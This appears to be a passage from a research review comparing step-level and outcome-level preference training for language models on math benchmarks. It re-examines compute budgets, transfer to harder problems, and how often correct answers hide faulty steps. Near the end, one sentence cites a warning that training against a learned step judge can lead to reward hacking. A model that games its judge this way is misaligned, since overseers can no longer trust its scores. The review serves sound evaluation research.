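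If computing time is proportional to the amount of text, eight rollouts per step would have taken about 29 times as long, or roughly 250 GPU-hours. On the eight-GPU server that Xu and colleagues used, that means 31 hours instead of one. A well-equipped university group could still manage this when working with short solutions and a small model.

Xu and colleagues also compared their reward model with the publicly available Math-Shepherd model, whose developers did use rollouts. They used each model to pick the best of eight solutions generated by MetaMath-Mistral-7B.

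| How the answer is chosen | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 28.2 | 77.7 |
| Majority vote | 32.4 | 81.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained with rollouts | 32.6 | 82.4 |
| Reward model trained without rollouts | 33.2 | 84.3 |

The cheap reward model won by 0.6 and 1.9 points. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models started from different language models and were trained on different data, so this is weaker evidence than the first experiment.

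Both experiments test how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions, not how well its scores work in preference training. Noisy labels might be good enough for choosing a solution, which requires only a rough ranking of the candidates, but too poor for building a step-level pair, which requires a correct comparison between two particular steps. A change of 1% is also about as large as many of the leads that step-level pairs have over outcome-level ones, so the experiment could not rule out a benefit of that size.

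### Giving both kinds of pair the same budget

Most comparisons use the same number of pairs for both methods or leave the number unstated. A fairer test of efficiency would equalise the amount of text the model generates for each method. In the worked example, 32 solutions plus their rollouts contain as much text as 928 whole solutions, so the outcome-level control would get 928 solutions.

The extra solutions would make it possible to form pairs for problems that otherwise produce none. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts include at least one correct solution only 48% of the time, while 928 attempts almost always do. The same applies to problems the model solves 98% of the time, where wrong solutions are scarce. Researchers could also use the budget for new problems, or for choosing better pairs, as Yi and colleagues did with a process reward model.

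More solutions to the same problems may not help much. Using sets of 8,000 and 16,000 synthetic problems, Setlur and colleagues increased the number of correct solutions written by the model itself from 10,000 to 50,000. The benefit levelled off, and on GSM8K the error rate eventually rose. They attribute this to faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers, which can't be detected by checking against an answer key. This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but it suggests that an outcome-level control should use most of its budget for new problems.

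Of the comparisons described so far, the *CPL* experiment comes closest to giving step-level and outcome-level pairs the same compute budget. Both kinds came from one tree search and so took the same computation to generate, and they performed almost equally well with ordinary DPO. But the outcome-level run was limited to solutions from that search, when the same computation could have produced many independently sampled solutions.

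Comparing at equal budgets matters less for Lu and colleagues' method, because its step-level pairs need no labelling beyond a check of the final answer. Their equal-data control is therefore close to an equal-budget control. The case that step-level pairs are worth making is strongest for this method, which does no extra work to find the error. For methods that use rollouts or tree search, an outcome-level run with the same budget might close a gap of one or two points.

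The cost also depends on whether the pairs can be reused. Lai and colleagues published their 10,000 pairs, and several other groups trained on them or drew problems from them. A judgement that a step is wrong holds for any model, so steps labelled once by careful reading can be used to train many models. Rollout labels are specific to one model, so researchers should ideally regenerate them for each new one.

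### Whether the gap shrinks as pairs are added

If the variance argument is right, outcome-level pairs should catch up with step-level pairs as the dataset grows. Testing this requires training on both kinds of pair at several dataset sizes.

Lai and colleagues varied the number of pairs only for step-level training. On MATH, the first 5,000 pairs added 1.0 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 to the 72-billion-parameter one, and the next 5,000 added 0 and 0.6. Step-level gains also shrink quickly, at least for pairs of this kind. There was no outcome-level run at 10,000 pairs, so the results do not show whether the gap between step-level and outcome-level training narrowed.

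Adding more outcome-level pairs helped in Liao and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Lu and colleagues' MathCoder run.

Setlur and colleagues varied the amount of data for both kinds of pair, and their results contradict the prediction. Step-level training kept improving as they added synthetic problems. Outcome-level training stayed flat according to their introduction and got worse according to a figure caption, but the gap grew in either case.

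These curves don't isolate the effect of the number of pairs, because Setlur and colleagues also increased the number of problems and used a different fine-tuned starting model for each dataset size. The step-level advantage could have grown because of the added data or the change in starting model. A better experiment would vary only the number of pairs and keep the starting model and problems fixed.

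Setlur and colleagues also derive a bound on how much step-level training improves on the fine-tuned model's success rate J:

$$J(\pi_{\text{step}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\gtrsim\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log Z_j\Big] \;-\; \Delta \;-\; \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad Z_j = \sum_s \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, e^{A(s)/\beta}$$

Here π_step is the model after step-level training and π_ref is the fine-tuned model. The sum in Z_j runs over the possible next steps s at point j of a solution. A(s) is the advantage of a step, Δ is the error from overestimating advantages, and c_0 is a constant. The printed theorem adds the last term, but the proof subtracts it.

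The first term measures how much the model could gain by choosing better steps. In the earlier example, where the model wrote the right sum with probability 0.7 and β was 0.5, Z is 0.7 × 1.72 + 0.3 × 0.28, or about 1.29. This term therefore gives a lower bound on the gain of 0.5 × log 1.29, or about 13 points. The success rate actually rises by 21 points, from 63% to 84%. If every possible step were equally good, Z would be 1 and the term would be zero.

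The last term shrinks as the number of problems D grows, but Δ does not, so more problems can't make up for bad step labels. Setlur and colleagues note that too many attempts per step make the overestimation worse, since a single lucky success can make a poor step look good. The bound compares step-level training only with the fine-tuned model, so it does not predict how the gap to outcome-level pairs changes with D.

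Setlur and colleagues also tested a fuller version of the method, which estimated step values in correct solutions as well as wrong ones. When a correct solution contained a step with a low value, they truncated the solution at that step and used it as a rejected output. This version had a lower error rate on MATH at every dataset size. But it needed more rollouts and produced more pairs, so the improvement could come from better labels or from more training data.

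## Results on harder and unfamiliar problems

Most of the scores so far come from GSM8K and MATH problems that resemble the training pairs, so a model could improve by learning patterns that suit those two datasets. If step-level pairs improve the reasoning itself, their advantage should carry over to other problems. Chen and colleagues claim that their method's advantage is greater on harder problems that take more steps.

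### What counts as out of distribution

Researchers call a test set out of distribution when its problems come from a different source than the training problems, so the label depends on the training set. Chen and colleagues treat GSM8K and MATH as familiar, and GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses as out of distribution. In *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained only on MATH problems, so they count GSM8K as out of distribution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* also uses GSM8K as its out-of-distribution test.

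A harder exam in the same style is a weak test of how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Part of GaoKao2023 comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and MATH includes problems from earlier years of the same contests. A model could score higher on a new edition just by making fewer mistakes with methods it already knows. DeepSeekMath, Llama-3 and Qwen2 also came out in 2024, after the 2023 exams were public, so their pretraining data may include some of the problems.

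Experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that problem style matters more than difficulty in how well gains from MATH problems carry over to other tests. Their method trains on individually scored steps instead of pairs and has no outcome-level control, so the results can't show which kind of pair is better. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on MATH and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, a harder set of contest problems. On a set they call Minerva Math, the average gain was 0.8 points, and two models lost between 2 and 3 points. The scores on this set fit a test of 272 problems, the size of OCWCourses, so it is almost certainly OCWCourses under another name.

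### Examination and undergraduate problems

On GaoKao2023, the outcome-level model of Chen and colleagues scored 45.4% and the model trained with their full step-level method scored 47.1%. On OCWCourses, the scores were 28.3% and 34.2%. The step-level model therefore solved six or seven more of the 385 GaoKao2023 problems and 16 more of the 272 OCWCourses problems. Without the regularisation term, which ties the DPO reward to the value head, the step-level scores were 46.2% and 32.1%, and the leads shrank to about three problems on GaoKao2023 and ten on OCWCourses.

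By the earlier significance calculation, the full method's lead on GaoKao2023 would be significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than 3% of the problems. Its lead on OCWCourses would be significant even if they disagreed on up to 25%, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. Without the extra loss term, that limit falls to 10%. The only clear lead therefore comes from the version that changes the loss as well as the pairs.

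Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning set-ups, each trained with two random seeds and tested on a set that, judging by the scores, also has 272 problems. In the three set-ups, the two runs differed by 10, 3 and 11 problems solved. Reinforcement learning may vary more from run to run than DPO does, but a gap of about ten problems can arise without any change in method.

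The claim about harder problems rests on a comparison with DeepSeekMath-Instruct, DeepSeek's own fine-tuned model, rather than with the outcome-level control. The table gives differences in percentage points.

| Test set | Starting model minus DeepSeekMath-Instruct | Full method minus DeepSeekMath-Instruct | Full method minus outcome-level | Method without regularisation minus outcome-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
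| GSM8K | −6.0 | −2.0 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| MATH | −0.5 | +2.1 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| GaoKao2023 | −0.8 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| OCWCourses | +9.5 | +16.2 | +5.9 | +3.8 |

The second column rises steadily, as Chen and colleagues say, but much of that rise existed before any preference training. Their starting model already led DeepSeekMath-Instruct by 9.5 points on OCWCourses and trailed it by 6 on GSM8K. Against the outcome-level control, the lead shrinks from GSM8K to MATH to GaoKao2023, then jumps on OCWCourses, so the claim of a growing lead depends on that one set of 272 problems.

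OCWCourses scores also depend heavily on the fine-tuning data. ToRA-Code and MARIO, two 34-billion-parameter models in the same results table, have similar scores on MATH (50.8% and 53.5%) but very different ones on OCWCourses (5.5% and 30.2%). Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on MARIO's data, which may explain its early lead over DeepSeekMath-Instruct. When they applied the full method to Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on GSM8K but only from 10.3% to 11.1% on OCWCourses, or about two problems. That model had no outcome-level control, but its gains don't increase with difficulty.

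### The re-test on four models

Xu and colleagues ran the same two tests on the four models from their re-test of Step-DPO. The table shows their results as problems solved rather than percentages.

| Starting model | GaoKao2023, start | GaoKao2023, outcome-level | GaoKao2023, step-level | OCWCourses, start | OCWCourses, outcome-level | OCWCourses, step-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 61 | 61 | 58 | 29 | 21 | 19 |
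| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 45 | 76 | 34 | 27 | 37 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 117 | 120 | 120 | 52 | 50 | 49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 127 | 34 | 125 | 43 | 22 | 43 |

Step-level training changed GaoKao2023 scores by −0.8 to +0.8 points, or two or three problems in either direction. If the models before and after training disagreed on only nine problems, chance would typically produce a difference of three. On OCWCourses the changes ranged from −3.7 to +1.1 points. The largest was MetaMath-Mistral's loss of ten problems, which would be significant only if training changed the result on no more than 26 problems. The same model lost eight problems after outcome-level training, so the loss is not specific to step-level pairs.

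The outcome-level runs on Llama-3 and Qwen2 broke down, as described earlier, so they are poor controls. DeepSeekMath is the soundest comparison because outcome-level training did not lower its scores on MATH or GSM8K. On that model, the two kinds of pair tied on GaoKao2023, and step-level pairs were one problem behind on OCWCourses. If the starting model's score replaces every outcome-level score that fell below it, step-level pairs trail by an average of 0.5 points on GaoKao2023 and 0.9 on OCWCourses. These deficits are small enough to be due to chance, but they do not show the larger lead for step-level pairs that Chen and colleagues found.

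Full-Step-DPO, which weights the steps of whole solutions, solved more problems than Step-DPO in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.3 points on each set. Most margins are under ten problems, and the two methods used different training data. Still, the consistent advantage suggests that training on single steps is not the best way to prepare a model for unfamiliar problems.

### Known problems with irrelevant facts added

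Changing a familiar problem is a better test of whether a model depends on surface patterns, because the mathematics stays the same. GSM-IC does this by inserting irrelevant facts into grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues used two versions of 1,000 problems each, one with two-step problems and one with longer ones.

Across the four models and both versions, step-level training raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over the starting models, or 25 more correct answers out of 8,000. On DeepSeekMath, it beat outcome-level training by 7 problems on one version and 12 on the other. This combined lead of 19 out of 2,000 would be statistically significant only if the step-trained and outcome-trained models disagreed on less than about 5% of the problems, and it is no larger than the usual lead of step-level pairs on GSM8K or MATH.

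GSM-IC tests for mistakes like the one in the earlier example, where a model added the cost of unbought CDs. DeepSeekMath still made that mistake after step-level training, but the version trained with Full-Step-DPO got the problem right.

### Competition problems

Lai and colleagues tested two 72-billion-parameter models on Odyssey-MATH, a set of competition-level problems, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They trained the models on the same pairs as before and described the results as evidence of "robust generalization capability". Neither test included an outcome-level control, so the results show only how much step-level training improved the starting models.

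| Starting model | Odyssey-MATH, start | Odyssey-MATH, step-level | AIME 2024, start | AIME 2024, step-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 44.2% | 47.0% | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 47.0% | 50.1% | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The main text doesn't give the size of Odyssey-MATH, but all twelve scores it lists fit a test of 387 problems. On a test of that size, the gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points are 11 and 12 more problems solved. They would be statistically significant only if training changed the result on no more than about 8% and 10% of the problems, respectively. Two similar gains make a real improvement fairly likely, although they aren't fully independent evidence because both models took the same test.

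The AIME results show almost nothing. One model solved two more problems and the other solved one fewer, so together they solved seven of 60 instead of six. The contest also took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2, so the models may have already seen the problems.

The 2025 AIME is a better test for a model released before it. *GPO* used a version of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, a few weeks before that year's contest, and beat outcome-level DPO by two problems out of 30. A contest too recent to be in the starting model's training data or the preference pairs is the right kind of test, but 30 problems are too few to detect anything except a very large lead.

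*Step-KTO* (2025) gives some evidence in favour of outcome-level pairs on contest problems. Its method trains on unpaired right-or-wrong labels for both steps and final answers. In the first round of training, it gained less on AIME 2024 and a 2023 contest set than Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, the outcome-level method with a likelihood term described earlier. Step-KTO showed stronger gains in later rounds. Because it also uses outcome labels and a different loss, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-level information.

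The Step-DPO baseline in *Step-KTO* leaves out every question that went unsolved in eight attempts, so the hardest problems may produce no step-level pairs for training, just as they may produce no outcome-level pairs.

### Whether the lead grows with difficulty

GSM8K and OCWCourses differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. MATH allows a cleaner comparison because its problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. *DiffCoT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy at each level for Llama-3-8B, Ministral3-8B and two Qwen3 models. The table shows averages across the four models, with gains in percentage points over the starting models.

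| MATH level | Starting accuracy (%) | Gain from Step-DPO | Gain from Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 55.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 36.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 (hardest) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The gains from Step-DPO show no trend with difficulty. The largest is at level 4, but almost three quarters of it comes from Ministral, whose accuracy there rose from 6.1% to 14.5%. Full-Step-DPO's gains increase with difficulty up to level 4, then drop at level 5, where the models solve very few problems.

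The table has two weaknesses. Cao and colleagues did not train a control model with DPO on whole solutions, so we can't tell from the gains whether step-level pairs' lead over outcome-level pairs changes with difficulty. The starting scores are also strangely low. Llama-3-8B scored 29% at level 2 and 13% or less at levels 3 to 5, which contain almost three quarters of the MATH test set. Lai and colleagues report 30% on the whole set for the instruction-tuned version of that model. A strict answer format or a short output limit could explain the difference, and either might affect long, difficult solutions most.

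The strongest evidence that the lead over outcome-level pairs grows with difficulty comes from the long-solution experiment by Xiong and colleagues, described earlier. For all three models, the lead was larger on AIME 2024 than on the easier MATH500, but each AIME lead was only three or four problems.

For the 2024 methods, the results on harder problems are too noisy to show whether the lead of step-level pairs grows with difficulty. In the four-model re-test, step-level pairs had no lead on these problems.

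Transfer beyond mathematics is even less certain. OCWCourses, which includes science and engineering problems, is the closest thing to a transfer test in the 2024 comparisons, but results on it conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues report gains on programming tests that they label out of domain, but their models had trained on about 4,000 programming problems, so the gains did not come from mathematics.

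Larger tests would help, because GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses have only 657 problems between them. If two models disagree on 10% of problems, it takes about 2,000 problems to detect a lead of 1.4 points, the median on MATH in the inventors' own comparisons. With 657 problems and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error of the lead is 1.2 points, so a lead of 1.4 points would often be missed.

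## Whether the steps become valid, not only the answers

Every score in the earlier sections depends only on the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning can count as right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, chosen as an especially bad case. In a GSM8K-style problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In a nonsensical second step, it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

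Step-level training is supposed to make the working correct as well as the answer. Correct working matters to students learning from the solution and to anyone using a model on a problem without an answer key. A lead of one or two points in final-answer accuracy could come with much sounder reasoning or with no improvement in reasoning. Very few of the experiments described so far checked whether the steps were valid.

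### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For process-based training, they fine-tuned it on the dataset's human-written solutions. For outcome-based training, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and fine-tuned it on those with correct final answers. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best model.

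Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. These mistakes are the hidden errors in the table. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | How the solution is picked | Wrong answers (%) | Hidden errors among right answers (%) |
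|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then outcome-based | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outcome-based | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

With a majority vote, the model trained on outcomes and the model trained on human solutions gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the outcome-based model reached correct answers through flawed steps far more often. Counting both kinds of error, the outcome-based model solved about 61% of the problems with valid steps, compared with about 69% for the model trained on human solutions.

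The size of that gap depends on whether one or both raters must find a mistake for a solution to count as faulty. Two people rated each solution, and the table shows the average of their verdicts. If both must find a mistake, the shares fall to 7.9% and 4.8%, and with 200 solutions per model, chance could easily produce that 3.1-point difference. If one is enough, the shares are 31.7% and 18.0%, and the difference is clearly significant.

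This experiment did not compare step-level and outcome-level pairs, although arguments for step-level training often start from it. Its process-based model was trained on complete human solutions. In nearly all the comparisons in the earlier sections, both models had been fine-tuned on worked solutions before they were trained on pairs. The closest match to that setup is the third row, where Uesato and colleagues added outcome-based training to a model already trained on human solutions. Its hidden errors rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change. Training on answers alone therefore did little harm to the reasoning of a model that had already learned from worked solutions.

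### Reward models that check the steps

Both kinds of reward model greatly reduced hidden errors. Picking solutions with a reward model trained only on final answers cut their share from 11.4% to 4.4%, and using one trained on human step labels cut it to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in 200. Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, but warn that this may hold only for problems like GSM8K's, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

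*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason in writing about a solution before judging it, and rewards it only for judging the final outcome correctly. The paper argues that this reward also improves step checking, because a model that checks the steps accurately will judge the outcome accurately more often. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

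*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger advantage for step labels. The OpenAI researchers paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and trained a reward model built on GPT-4 to predict the labels. They trained a second reward model on final answers, using 100 solutions per problem. Each reward model then picked one of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The step-trained model's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained model's 63.8%, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote. The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to having many more step labels.

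The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled version with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways: each step separately, the whole solution as judged by the large model, and the whole solution as judged by the answer key. Step labels did best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also beat those from the answer key, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Part of the weakness of outcome labels therefore comes from the answer key itself, and a better method of using those labels would not remove it.

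These results are not evidence about preference pairs. A reward model scores finished solutions, and training it does not change the model that writes them, which Lightman and colleagues deliberately left alone. Preference training changes the solution-writing model by contrasting two outputs, and it can fail in ways a reward model cannot, for instance by making both outputs less likely. Lightman and colleagues also judged their reward models by the final answers of the solutions those models chose, so they did not measure whether the steps were valid.

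### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

Hidden errors are a much bigger problem on hard mathematics than on GSM8K. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had people with doctoral-level mathematical training look for the earliest error in each one. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a single step is wrong, based on the average length of the error-free solutions and the assumption that every step is equally likely to be wrong.

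| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step | Share | Approximate rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 9.4% |

OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH consist of competition and Olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step.

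These shares depend on how Zheng and colleagues selected and labelled the solutions. They balanced the sample so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated, so the figures do not describe any one model. They also counted a missing justification as an error, which is strict for a model that only has to produce a number. Three to five annotators read each solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed, and those may have included many of the hardest cases. The increase with difficulty is too large for these choices to explain easily, and it appeared for all twelve models.

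In the hand check described earlier, Lu and colleagues found two wrong steps in 87 solutions, so at most 2.3% of the solutions contained an error. About half their data came from GSM8K and half from MATH, and at the *ProcessBench* rates for that mix, about ten of the 87 would be faulty. A gap that large is probably not due to chance. Their model did its arithmetic by running Python code, which removes one common source of mistakes, and their filter had already removed solutions that mentioned errors. They may also have checked the steps less strictly than three mathematicians working independently.

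#### What hidden errors do to the labels

If the *ProcessBench* shares are typical, nearly one in five chosen solutions in outcome-level pairs on MATH trains the model on a wrong step, and on Omni-MATH about half do. A step-level pair that stops after one step is less likely to contain an error. At the per-step rates in the table, about 3% of chosen steps would be wrong on MATH and 9% on Omni-MATH, even if nobody checked them. Final-answer accuracy may not reflect this advantage, and pairs that continue to the end of the solution lose most of it.

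Labels from rollouts have the same problem because they also depend on final answers. Zheng and colleagues object to rollout labels for this reason and because the labels depend on the model that wrote the rollouts. They tested how well several process reward models find the earliest error in a solution, using an F1 score that is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels, scored 29.5 on MATH and 23.8 on Omni-MATH. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 62.6 and 44.3.

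The two reward models started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained its main comparison models under the same set-up. The model that learned from pseudo-labels, which substitute for human annotations, still had a very low F1 score on *ProcessBench*. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

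Lu et al., Hwang et al. and Xiong et al. label steps using only the final answers. Lai et al. have a person or GPT-4 read the working, so methods like theirs will probably do more for readers who want valid steps for their own sake.

### Labels for steps and answers together

*Step-KTO* is the only preference-training experiment covered here that reports how often the trained model's right answers contain faulty steps. It extends KTO, a method that learns from single outputs marked good or bad and needs no pairs. Leaving out constant weights, the KTO loss for a solution y is

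$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y) - z)\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z - \Delta(y))\big) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of y since training began, as in DPO, and z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss falls as right solutions become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Step-KTO adds a second loss of the same form for each step, using that step's label and change in probability.

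Combining the whole-solution loss with the step loss addresses the credit-assignment problem without requiring solutions to share an opening. For example, the wrong solution to the clip problem starts with a correct sentence about May, then adds 48 and 24 to get 62. The whole-solution loss pushes down the probability of every token, including those in the May sentence. The step loss pushes the May sentence up and the wrong sum down. If the two losses have equal weight, then at the start of training the pushes on the May sentence cancel and the push on the wrong sum doubles.

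In each training round, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem, a rule-based program checked the final answers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps. The labelling prompt included the correct solution and an instruction to label a step negative only if it was clearly wrong and stopped the solution from progressing. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 53.4% before the first round.

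| Method | What its labels judge | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on right solutions | Answers | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| IPO | Answers, in pairs | 52.6 | |
| SimPO | Answers, in pairs | 55.8 | |
| Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization | Answers, in pairs | 58.2 | 55.4 |
| Step-DPO | Steps, in pairs | 56.8 | |
| KTO | Answers | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| Step-KTO | Answers and steps | 59.4 | 63.2 |

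Step-KTO raised the score by 9.8 points, or 49 problems. KTO, which used only final answers, raised it by 36 problems, 13 fewer. That difference would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 9% of the test problems. With two 70-billion-parameter models, each trained for one round, Step-KTO beat KTO by three problems on one and five on the other.

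In the first round, Step-DPO, which uses step-level pairs, beat two of the outcome-level methods. But it solved seven fewer problems than Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, the outcome-level method with an added likelihood term.

### Did the steps improve?

*Step-KTO* used a different model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for errors in the working of every MATH500 solution with a right answer. At the start, it found errors in 27.3% of these solutions. After three rounds, the share was 19.9% for Step-KTO and 21.1% for KTO.

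We can also calculate the underlying counts from the published percentages, because the accuracy scores give the number of right answers. All seven percentages match a whole number of solutions.

| Round | KTO: right answers | KTO: flagged as faulty | Step-KTO: right answers | Step-KTO: flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 267 | 73 (27.3%) | 267 | 73 (27.3%) |
| 1 | 281 | 69 (24.6%) | 297 | 68 (22.9%) |
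| 2 | 297 | 67 (22.6%) | 318 | 66 (20.8%) |
| 3 | 303 | 64 (21.1%) | 316 | 63 (19.9%) |

After every round, Step-KTO had one fewer right answer with a flagged step than KTO. Its share of right answers with a flagged step is lower almost entirely because it got more answers right. The final gap of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment gives no real evidence that step labels made right answers sounder than answer labels did. Step-KTO's fall from 27.3% to 19.9% is only borderline significant, and KTO achieved most of it without step labels. Step-KTO compares more favourably on the number of right answers with no flagged step, with 253 to KTO's 239.

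The judge, QwQ, also makes mistakes, so some or even most of the solutions it flagged could be false alarms. It scored 78.7 on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*. If it was about equally accurate on faulty and flawless solutions, it wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the flawless ones there, about the same share as it flagged among the final models' solutions.

In one of the published examples, QwQ seems to have been too strict. The problem asks how many real values of x make √(120 − √x) an integer. The model listed the perfect squares up to 120 and included 121 by mistake, then removed it in the next sentence because it was too large. It counted correctly and answered 11. QwQ flagged the step because 121 should not have been on the list. That was a real mistake, but a teacher would probably not call the solution invalid.

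The model that labelled the training steps, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored lower still, with 48.2 on the same part of *ProcessBench*, although the Step-KTO prompt showed it the correct solution and that test did not. Using a different model for the final check was sensible, because *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training against a learned step judge can lead to reward hacking, which the training judge might miss. Human raters, or a stronger model that raises fewer false alarms, could settle the question fairly cheaply by reading a few hundred solutions from each model.

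### Rankings and highlighted tokens

Other papers offer indirect evidence that step-level training teaches models to recognise mistakes. Lai and colleagues' outcome-level models ranked validation pairs poorly, and their reward gap soon stopped growing.

But a model can rank two given steps correctly and still write a wrong one. In the earlier example with three possible sums, training moved the right sum further ahead of the rejected one, but a third, wrong sum remained the most likely. The gap is also hard to compare between methods because it adds up changes over every token, and a whole solution has many more tokens than a step.

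In two examples, Lu and colleagues coloured each token of a flawed solution by how much training had changed its probability, for a model trained with their step-level pairs and for one trained with outcome-level pairs. The first solution, from GSM8K, computes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4) instead of 12 − 4. The second, from MATH, tries to find the remainder when 8·10¹⁸ + 1¹⁸ is divided by 9, but adds the remainders 8, 1 and 1 instead of multiplying the first two and adding the third. They report that the colouring highlighted both mistakes for the step-level model and neither for the outcome-level model.

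Two examples picked by a method's inventors cannot show how often this happens. According to the captions, darker tokens have a higher reward, which would mean that training had made the highlighted mistakes more likely, so the captions probably have the scale reversed. A proper test would count how often the largest drop in probability in *ProcessBench*'s annotated solutions falls on the step that the experts marked.

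### Pairs chosen for the quality of their reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning quality in the training data. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of whole solutions, varying the ability of the models that wrote the solutions, whether the answers were right, and how well an AI judge rated the reasoning. They scored the trained models on benchmark accuracy, so the results show which pairs raise scores but not whether the models' own steps became more valid.

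Whether the answers were right made surprisingly little difference in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They took one smaller model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems and made preference pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Training on each set of pairs raised the starting model's average on the mathematics tests from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual arrangement, which prefers a right answer to a wrong one, did best, but pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one also helped.

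Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The reversed pairs don't fit that explanation well. A model's wrong solutions are probably worse reasoned on average than its right ones, so if reasoning quality drove the gains, training the model to prefer the wrong solutions should have done harm. The gains may come partly from a more general effect of preference training on this model, or from differences between single runs.

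In the more direct test, the judge rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including arithmetic accuracy and step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before. Selecting the pairs with the largest gap in step coherence worked most consistently. On the harder mathematics tests, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one quality came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. However, a wider gap did not improve mathematics much when Lee and colleagues used stronger models to write the chosen solutions. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, and accuracy in mathematics barely changed, while scores in science and programming rose.
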